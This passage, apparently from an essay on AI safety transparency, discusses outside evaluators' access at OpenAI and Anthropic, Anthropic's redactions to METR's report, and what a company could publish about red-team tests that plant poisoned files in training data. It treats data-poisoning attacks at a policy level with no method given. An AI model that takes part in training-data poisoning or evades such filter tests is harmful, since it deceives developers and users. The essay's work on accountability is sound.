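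Apollo Research can't publish what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

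### Why companies keep the details secret

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Its arrangement with METR is meant to address this by letting outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories such as customer data and model design.

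METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much a company can redact from a published assessment. It covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the safety of its data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could speed up other AI developers.

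The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

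Companies also have a security reason, given by Banerjee and Aarne, to keep their training data filters secret. Forethought suggests that companies might have to restrict the details of their audits as well. These are good reasons to hide how a filter works, but much weaker reasons to hide whether anyone has tested it.

Gyges thinks access alone won't make METR a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also notes that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. These objections matter more as a company redacts more evidence, because the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. However, METR did tell readers that most of its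 best evidence was missing, a disclosure Anthropic would not have chosen to publicise.

### What could a company safely publish?

A company could report the results of a pipeline test in a few lines, as in the invented example of the coding assistant. Those results wouldn't help a rival build a better model. An attacker would learn that one kind of attack had worked, but not how to write the files.

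It would still be unwise to publish the test results before fixing the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. A company could use that time to improve its checks and repeat the test with new files, then publish both sets of results.

The harder problem is that readers can learn little from the numbers unless they know how well the red team disguised the poison, which is the detail a company has most reason to hide. An outside evaluator could choose the planted files and give the full details to a board committee, as Transluce will do with its findings. The public report would contain only the counts and the evaluator's opinion of how difficult the test was. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but on a much narrower question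 than whether the whole company is safe.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where AI companies and US security agencies would exchange information about threats. Companies might tell the centre about a successful poisoning attack that they would never disclose publicly, and other developers could then check their own data for it. The centre would do little for the developer of the coding assistant, who has to choose between two base models and probably wouldn't be a member. Even a rough published count from each supplier would give that developer something to compare.
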